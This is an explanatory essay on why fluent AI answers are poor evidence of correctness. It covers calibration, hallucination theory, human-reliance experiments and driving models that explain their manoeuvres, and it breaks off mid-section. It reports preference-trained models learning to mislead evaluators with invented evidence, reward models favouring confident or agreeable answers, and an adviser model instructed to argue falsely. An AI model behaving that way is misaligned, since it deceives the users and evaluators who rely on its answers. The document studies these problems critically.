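# Grounds for trusting AI decisions: why fluent output is not enough

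## Fluency, reliability and trust: the basic distinctions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write prose that is hard to tell from a competent person's. How well the prose reads is a separate matter from how often it is right. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran a small test in May 2025, asking three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, with Harvard and 2005, and Llama a third, with MIT and 2007. Each answer looks like a real dissertation in the field, but all three have the wrong title and the wrong year; the correct year was 2001. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the example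 still shows that a wrong answer may carry no sign in its wording that it is a guess, so a reader would have to look up the dissertation to find out.

### The terms

*Fluency* is how natural, well-formed and confident an output looks to a person, regardless of its accuracy. All three wrong titles are fluent. *Reliability* is how often a system decides correctly on a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. For example, a chatbot without web access might give the exact title for 62 of 100 computer science dissertations. The task and conditions need to be stated because the same chatbot might get 95 right with a search engine and 10 right for dissertations from before 1950.

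Reliability can also drop from one kind of question to the next while the prose stays equally good. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), seven endocrinologists scored four AI systems' answers to questions about type 2 diabetes. The systems did well on facts and lifestyle advice and consistently worse on reasoning about medication. Chen and colleagues call polished language that conveys an authority the clinical content does not support a "fluency illusion".

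*Reliance* is acting on a system's output, and it is appropriate when it matches how reliable the system is. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as behaviour and trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of another. A programmer in a hurry, for example, may paste in generated code without trusting it. Overreliance means relying on a system for more than it can do. One of the paper's examples is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. The opposite failure, ignoring a system that is usually right, also has drawbacks.

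*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. For example, 80% of the claims a calibrated forecaster makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates two groups, such as right and wrong answers. (This statistical term is unrelated to unfair treatment, which is called disparity or bias.) The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

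A system can be well calibrated but unable to tell positive cases from negative ones, or the reverse. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, because wet and dry days get the same score. A service that forecasts 99% before every wet day and 98% before every dry one has an AUC of 1.0 but is very poorly calibrated.

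An explanation of a decision is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the decision. Suppose that software for reading chest X-rays has come to depend on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, because the sickest patients came from that hospital. An explanation that described shadows on the left lung would be plausible but not faithful, because a faithful one would mention the stamp. Covering the stamp and running the software again would show whether the verdict depended on it. This is the simplest kind of *counterfactual test*, which involves changing one input or one stated reason and checking whether the decision changes as it should.

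### Why good prose used to count as evidence

Judging a speaker partly by fluency is a sensible rule. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) point out in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that fluency in everyday talk tends to go with familiarity, honesty and skill in communicating. Confidence has a similar effect, and jurors in a classic mock-trial study found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. But the rule can mislead, because people infer accuracy from ease of reading even when an experimenter has produced that ease artificially. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* reviews evidence that repeated exposure also makes a statement easier to take in, and that people then more often judge it true. The paper asks whether this habit is justified, and considers the view that a belief is justified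 when the process behind it reliably leads to truth. On that view, the answer depends on the environment, because the same habit may be reliable in one environment and not in another.

Before language models came into wide use, writing well on a hard subject took knowledge and effort. Economists call such writing a costly signal, a concept that draws on Michael Spence's 1973 work. It is informative when people who lack the underlying quality find it too hard to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs with a short written proposal. Before the models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job posting raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because better-tailored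 proposals tended to involve more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, the better-tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) found that the correlation between how well cover letters were tailored and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI cover-letter tool arrived on a large online labour platform. The drop was larger among experienced employers, and employers turned to workers' job histories instead.

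Science shows a similar change, though the evidence is weaker. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference when they detected no help from a language model, but with a lower chance when they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Publication is a rough measure of quality, the detector used only abstracts, and the study cannot establish cause. The data also end in June 2024, so the model-assisted writing came from models that are now old.

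In all these cases, a person who knows something about the job or the experiment still vouches for the text. A model that answers alone has no such person behind its answer, and it writes a paragraph on an obscure dissertation as easily as one on the capital of France. Its good prose therefore doesn't require the effort that once made such prose informative.

### How training rewards text that looks right

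Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. This produces a base model, which is trained to match the kind of text people write. No step in pretraining checks whether a sentence is true.

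This target is much easier to hit for form than for fact. Spelling, grammar and the layout of a citation follow patterns that recur millions of times. The date of one person's birthday follows no pattern, and if it occurs once or never in the training text, there is little to learn from. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They imagine a test in which a model must sort statements into valid and false, half of them valid text and half random errors, where a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If m is the share it sorts wrongly, then the share e of errors in the text it generates obeys

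e ≥ 2m − r − δ

Here r is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. For birthdays r is tiny, because each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. Where the facts follow no pattern, sorting valid statements from false ones is close to a coin toss, so m approaches one half and the bound on e approaches 1. A related result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These results hold even when the training text contains no errors. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid the errors the theorem predicts, but pretraining does not produce such a model because its output would be a very poor match for human writing.

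The second stage, post-training, makes the base model useful, and much of it relies on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes some datasets in which another language model takes the rater's place.

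A rater with a few minutes can easily see how long, orderly and assured an answer is, but establishing whether it is true takes more work. Preference training therefore amplifies surface features. Answers grow longer because raters prefer longer ones, and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* attributes much of the measured gain from such training to length. Raters and reward models also favour lists and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes confidence among the known biases of reward models, meaning that they prefer assertive wording even where the assurance does not reflect correctness. In the evidence that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects, agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what raters choose. That paper's main finding is that correcting one such bias by itself shifts the training pressure elsewhere.

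Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects people who check the answers. They trained a small model on human preferences and had 35 paid evaluators judge its answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge short programs. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model supported wrong choices with selected or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments, which are plausible explanations in the sense above. The models had seven billion parameters and the evaluators had limited time, so the figures do not carry over to current systems.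 Kalai and colleagues, however, cite several preference-training methods that have reduced errors such as common misconceptions.

Test scores have the same effect as raters. Most benchmarks, the standard exams for language models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers who choose models by these scores favor models that guess, and a reader can't tell a specific guess from a specific fact by its wording.

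### The argument in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this reduces fluency's value as evidence. The figures below are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 answers from a source are right, so a person should believe an answer with probability 0.8 before reading it. Suppose first that the source is human, and writes fluently in 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That gives 640 fluent right answers and 60 fluent wrong ones, so a fluent answer is right with probability 640/700, or 0.91. Only 160 of the 300 clumsy answers are right, so clumsiness lowers the probability to 0.53.

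Now suppose the source is a model that is fluent in 99% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones. If 800 of its 1,000 answers are right, it gives 792 fluent right answers and 194 fluent wrong ones. About 80% of the fluent answers are therefore right, but so are 80% of all its answers, so the reader learns almost nothing from fluency. A clumsy answer would still be a warning, but only 14 of the 1,000 are clumsy.

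The odds form of the theorem shows where the difference lies:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(fluent | right) / P(fluent | wrong)

Before reading, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 for both the human and the model. How much fluency should raise those odds depends on how much more often right answers are fluent than wrong ones. That ratio is 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7, for the human and 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, for the model. A source that is always fluent has a ratio of exactly 1, so its fluency doesn't change the odds. A reader who applies the human's ratio to the model will expect about 86 errors in 1,000 fluent answers and get about 197.

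There is a fair objection to this. Over the years the more fluent models have also tended to be the more accurate ones, so fluency would seem to be evidence after all. Accuracy does tend to grow with size. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models judge whether conclusions followed from premises, and accuracy went from 50% for a model of 0.6 billion parameters to 94% for one of 8 billion when the models could only choose between YES and NO. (When they could answer freely, the largest did worse than one half its size, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word.)

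The objection is right about choosing between models, but it does not help a reader judge a single answer. Suppose an older model is right 50% of the time and writes fluently in 60% of its right answers and 58% of its wrong ones. A newer model is right 90% of the time and writes fluently in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. If a reader gets unlabelled answers from both in equal numbers, the probability that any given answer is right is 0.70. If the answer is fluent, the probability rises to 0.75, because the answer probably came from the newer model. Once the reader knows that it did, the probability is 0.90 before considering fluency and 0.901 after. Fluency adds so little here because it was mainly evidence of which model wrote the answer, and the reader already knows that. Chatbot users nearly always know which model they are using.

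Researchers who look for signs of correctness inside models must avoid the same confusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* notes that a detector that compares answers to different questions can succeed just by recognising hard questions. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes that shortcut.

### Epistemia and the reply to it

Some researchers go further and argue that a language model contains nothing that could separate truth from falsehood. They call the resulting condition *epistemia*, a term from *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models rate the credibility of news sources. Quattrociocchi and colleagues define it as a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation, so that users feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it. Their reason is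 that a model draws each token from a probability distribution, and true and false continuations come from the same distribution by the same process. They conclude that models "lack metacognition entirely", and that a chatbot's "I'm not sure" is one more likely phrase, with no measurement of doubt behind it. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi maintains that a model can tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one only by analogy to earlier patterns of language.

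The evidence on training supports the part of this that concerns users, but the part about models is an empirical claim, and its strong form is wrong.

The main counter-evidence comes from an Apple paper, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked a model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In base models this confidence closely matched accuracy. For example, among questions with 70% confidence, about 70% of the leading answers were right. The paper's explanation is part proof and part conjecture. If a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, a simple adjustment would improve its predictions of the training text, and long training should already have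 made that adjustment. So next-word prediction, which the epistemia argument is based on, tends to give models a usable measure of uncertainty.

Other work finds such information before a model begins its answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models at that point. The classifier separated questions a model had the answer to from those it never got right in eight tries, with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.95. Question length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.58.

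The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic problems, although the correct answer to half of them was NO, so its answers did not help distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet the probability it gave to YES relative to NO was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, and a classifier using its internal activity reached an AUC of 0.96. Like the weather service with its 99% and 98%, the model discriminated well but had its threshold in the wrong place. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

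These results have limits. On a task that involved following an ant's moves across a grid, Villuri and colleagues found almost no hidden verdict inside the model once the paths grew too long for it to work out the answer. They also found that for ordinary written answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the internal activity did. The text of an answer can therefore hold some information about whether it is correct, but extracting that information took a classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which an ordinary reader does not have. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over using the prompt alone. Its explanation is that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, which a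 model need not represent.

The information exists in uneven amounts, and very little of it reaches the reader. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after pretraining systematically breaks the calibration of base models, and that having a model write out its reasoning before answering also breaks it. Both practices are normal in commercial chatbots. Their interfaces rarely display a probability, and experiments have measured a gap between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own.

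Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object on different grounds. They accept the warning about fluency but reject the comparison behind it, between a person who has colleagues, records, instruments and institutions and a model that has none of these. People reason badly too, and human knowledge is often dependable because review and replication catch the errors. Astronomers rely on telescopes, which perceive nothing, as part of a practice that checks the results. On this view, a model's lack of beliefs does not settle whether anyone may rely on it, though the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that generative AI is untrustworthy. Cabitza and Colombo would ask which task people have given the model, and at what points someone verifies the result and takes responsibility for it.

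## Experiments on how people judge AI answers

A language model's internal probabilities hold some information about whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches someone reading the answer. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Most had no special knowledge of the topics.

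The answers came from three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam for language models with questions from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions in a few words each.

The researchers measured *model confidence* on a multiple-choice question as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose (A, B, C or D). For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". To measure *human confidence*, they gave each participant 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants never saw the model's probabilities.

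### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues scored calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For example, suppose a reader rates 20 answers as 90% likely to be right, and 12 of them are. The reader rates another 20 as 60% likely to be right, and 10 of them are. The reader is off by 30 percentage points in the first bin and 10 in the second, so the ECE is the average, 0.20. The study measured discrimination with the AUC.

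In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations as the models normally write them. The "matched wording" columns come from a second experiment, described below.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | ECE, readers with matched wording | AUC, model | AUC, readers | AUC, readers with matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
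| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. It was large for the multiple-choice questions, where readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, and small for trivia. The *discrimination gap* is the same comparison for the AUC, and it was large for all three models. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% of the time.

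The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made hard ones more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUC, though, because a general expectation about a model raises the score of its right and wrong answers alike.

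### What longer explanations and matched wording did

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three formats (a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement with no reasons). For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations, 34 for the short ones and 9 for the bare statements.

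Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, which is no real difference.

A small study with GPT-5 suggests that people may be best at spotting errors in answers of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers contained a planted error. Participants judged these wrong answers correctly an estimated 54% of the time when they were of medium length, 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long. But there were only two or three wrong answers of each length, so the difference could easily come from the questions.

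Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model's wording followed its confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" only when that confidence was low. They reused the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, and didn't show matched explanations to new participants. This narrowed both gaps, as the table shows. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best result on these same ratings, which makes the figures look a little better than they should. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations.

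Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% right and the model got 52%. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Participants who were warned that an answer was doubtful had no better one to give, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

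### Confident words in five languages

Real models often use confident wording when they shouldn't. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in every answer, because models seldom add one unprompted. The *overconfidence rate* is the share of answers with a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure", that were wrong. For GPT-4o it ranged from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

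The researchers then measured reliance among bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Multiplying the two rates gives the paper's measure:

overreliance risk = overconfidence rate × reliance rate on strong phrases

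For GPT-4o in Japanese, 14.85% of confidently worded answers would be wrong and people would rely on 78.91% of those, so 11.72% of confidently worded answers would be both wrong and relied on. The English figure is 7.47%.

The measure is a rough projection because it combines exam questions with geography trivia. It also leaves out how often a model uses strong phrases. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, like "I think", which should lower the overall risk. But the same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than an English speaker might expect.

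Confident wording can also make people less likely to notice a flaw in an argument. In Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 crowdworkers each judged one case, made up of a picture and short text about a social situation, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation, or chain of thought. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote sound explanations, and the researchers altered some of them to contain one kind of error each. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those that left out a necessary step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations.

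On a scale from 1 to 7, people who noticed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average. People who overlooked it rated their trust at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the explanations that six image-reading models wrote on their own. When those models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the planted errors, they too did worst on missing steps, so asking a second model to check the reasoning doesn't reliably catch them.

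To test the effect of tone, Park and colleagues changed only words such as "might" and "definitely". Participants flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their trust and their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. These percentages seem to include sound explanations, since the average for flawed ones alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

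"I am not sure" strongly affected readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, but tone did not change trust in this one. One possible reason is that people have their own opinions about moral questions, and trust in this study closely followed agreement with the verdict. The phrasing may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." did.

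### Which explanations help

If long, confident explanations persuade people regardless of accuracy, other kinds might do better. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds on hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

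One group of 25 saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
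| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people told right answers from wrong ones better with any kind of explanation than with none, and they did as well with the full reasoning trace as with a two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer. These results don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations really help. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls *false trust*, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and was 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

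People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. But they also accepted right answers less often than with a full trace or a one-sided argument. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

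People were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind, although another model had written them after the answers were given. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

Explanations did well in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who read a model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both figures were the highest of any kind of support in the study, and this was the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. The task probably explains much of the difference. An LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs, so a careful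 person can check each step of an explanation against the text. A chemistry problem may depend on a fact the reader doesn't know, and then the reader has to accept even a detailed explanation without being able to check it.

### Stakes, feedback and expertise

Most of these participants were laypeople with little at stake. Steyvers and colleagues paid a flat fee and told people not to look up the trivia answers. Palod and colleagues offered a bonus, which gave people a reason to try, but their judgments were still right only 54% to 60% of the time. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. More effort may not help much if people have nothing to check an answer against.

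Feedback makes a bigger difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and analysis plans were published in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI adviser, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

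The third experiment is the clearest, because it assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. Some students discussed the questions with the adviser, and the rest saw only its answer. In the first four rounds the adviser was either always right or always wrong. In the last round it argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident in (95% on average). Students who had conversations and learned the correct answer after each round gave in 67% of the time if the adviser had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference, so four wrong answers had not measurably reduced the adviser's influence.

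In the earlier rounds without feedback, however, the adviser persuaded these students in 81% of the conversations where they disagreed with it and it was arguing for the right answer, but in only 48% of those where it was arguing for the wrong one. So they often resisted a false argument on a question they felt sure about, but they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback. People gave in to it in 90% of final rounds if it had always been right before, and in 55% if it had been right half the time. Over all rounds, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers given the same instructions. These rates show that newer models can still talk people into wrong answers, but not how often people accept ordinary errors, because an adviser told to persuade is more dangerous than one that makes unintended mistakes.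 GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are now old, and neither Jones and colleagues nor Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison between human confidence and a model's internal confidence.

Experts can check an answer against their own knowledge, which helps. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 exam questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from an assistant built on the model Llama 4 Scout, along with the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

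In 48 decisions, the doctors' initial answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of them, but whether they did so depended heavily on the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did.

The numbers are small, and a doctor who was already persuaded may have rated the source more generously. Trusting the citations was also reasonable on the whole, since the assistant was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in at least one source, and 66% of the time otherwise. Citations, like good prose, are usually informative but can be most persuasive when they mislead.

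Experts can also wrongly reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites studies in which experts tend to reject even superior advice, while novices tend to follow poor advice. In 171 decisions, the dermatologists were initially wrong and the assistant was right, and in 61 of those they did not take its answer.

### Remedies in the interface

The simplest remedy is to have the model state its confidence, but this helps only if the stated confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be right. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, and the gap grew as questions got harder. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two did better than the human tester on a score that rewards accurate confidence, but several did worse than a calibrated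 guesser, and newer models were not always better than older ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing an author's age, the stated confidence of five out of six leading models did not help predict whether they were right, and a high figure mostly reflected which model was answering.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how people use information about an AI's uncertainty. They gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw uncertain words shaded red. Participants could search the web and follow links to check the answers.

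None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays didn't raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The scores for each step also led people to check less elsewhere, apparently because the scores already felt like a check. This is a drawback because a web search can catch an error even when the model's confidence is high.

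Explanations for both sides are more promising, although the evidence from Palod and colleagues is thin. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for judging AI answers, notes that such explanations have shown promise for checking claims and may reduce but not eliminate overreliance.

Another approach is friction, which means making people do some of the work before they can use an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested model advice that implied the answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out. It also tested adding a disclaimer about the model's limits and highlighting uncertain text. Palod and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the remedies reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. If a remedy makes people more suspicious of all advice, they avoid some errors but also reject good advice.

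Jones and colleagues' third experiment shows the same trade-off when the explanation is removed altogether. Students were misled less often, but they also had less to help them judge the answer. In the last round, those who saw only a line stating the adviser's answer accepted the false answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. But in the earlier rounds without feedback, students shown a bare answer that contradicted their own switched to it about as often when it was wrong (32%) as when it was right (25%).

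## Driving models that explain their manoeuvres in words

A driving model that explains itself also plans a path for the car, so researchers can change the explanation and measure in metres how far the path moves. With a chatbot, readers often have only more text to compare the explanation with.

### From camera images to a reason and a path

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a system that takes in images, writes text and outputs movements. In driving, it works roughly like this:

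1. Cameras supply recent images from one or more directions, and the car supplies its own recent speed and position. Many models also receive a navigation instruction, such as "turn left".
2. An image encoder turns the images into lists of numbers that a language model can process together with words.
3. The language model writes a text, one token at a time, about the scene and what the car should do.
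4. A planner outputs waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach at set moments, for example 24 points over the next six seconds.
5. A controller turns the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking. The car moves, and the process starts again with new images.

Models differ in how the text reaches the planner. AutoVLA writes the text and then the path, as further tokens that each stand for a small movement. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence, and a separate planner uses the language model's internal record of both the images and the sentence. ORION answers several questions about the scene, but its planner receives only a list of numbers summarising what the language model has processed, so the text can affect the path only by changing those numbers.

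Suppose a driving model writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) call this a double promise that the stated reason helped to shape the path and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. Either part can be false even if there is a pedestrian and the car slows down. For example, the model may have reacted to the brake lights of the car ahead, which would make its explanation plausible but not faithful.

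These are all research models. Researchers have tested their explanations on recorded drives and in simulators, so the findings do not measure the safety of any robotaxi fleet. Measuring that would require crash rates from real roads.

### Editing the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues, who work at the South Korean university KAIST, published their tests of AutoVLA, ORION and the two Alpamayo models in October 2026. They kept the camera images the same, replaced the model's text with an edited version, and let the model plan a new path. They used five edits:

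- *Negation* reverses the decision with a fixed template. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian" becomes a statement that the road is clear and the car should keep its speed.
- *Mistake* has another language model rewrite the decision so that it is wrong, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- *Swap* inserts the decision from a different scene.
- *Deletion* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces the text with an equal number of meaningless tokens.

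Negation, mistake and swap change the meaning, while deletion and filler test whether the model needs any text at all.

The researchers measured the distance between two paths as the average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between corresponding waypoints:

ADE(a, b) = (1/T) × Σ |aₜ − bₜ|

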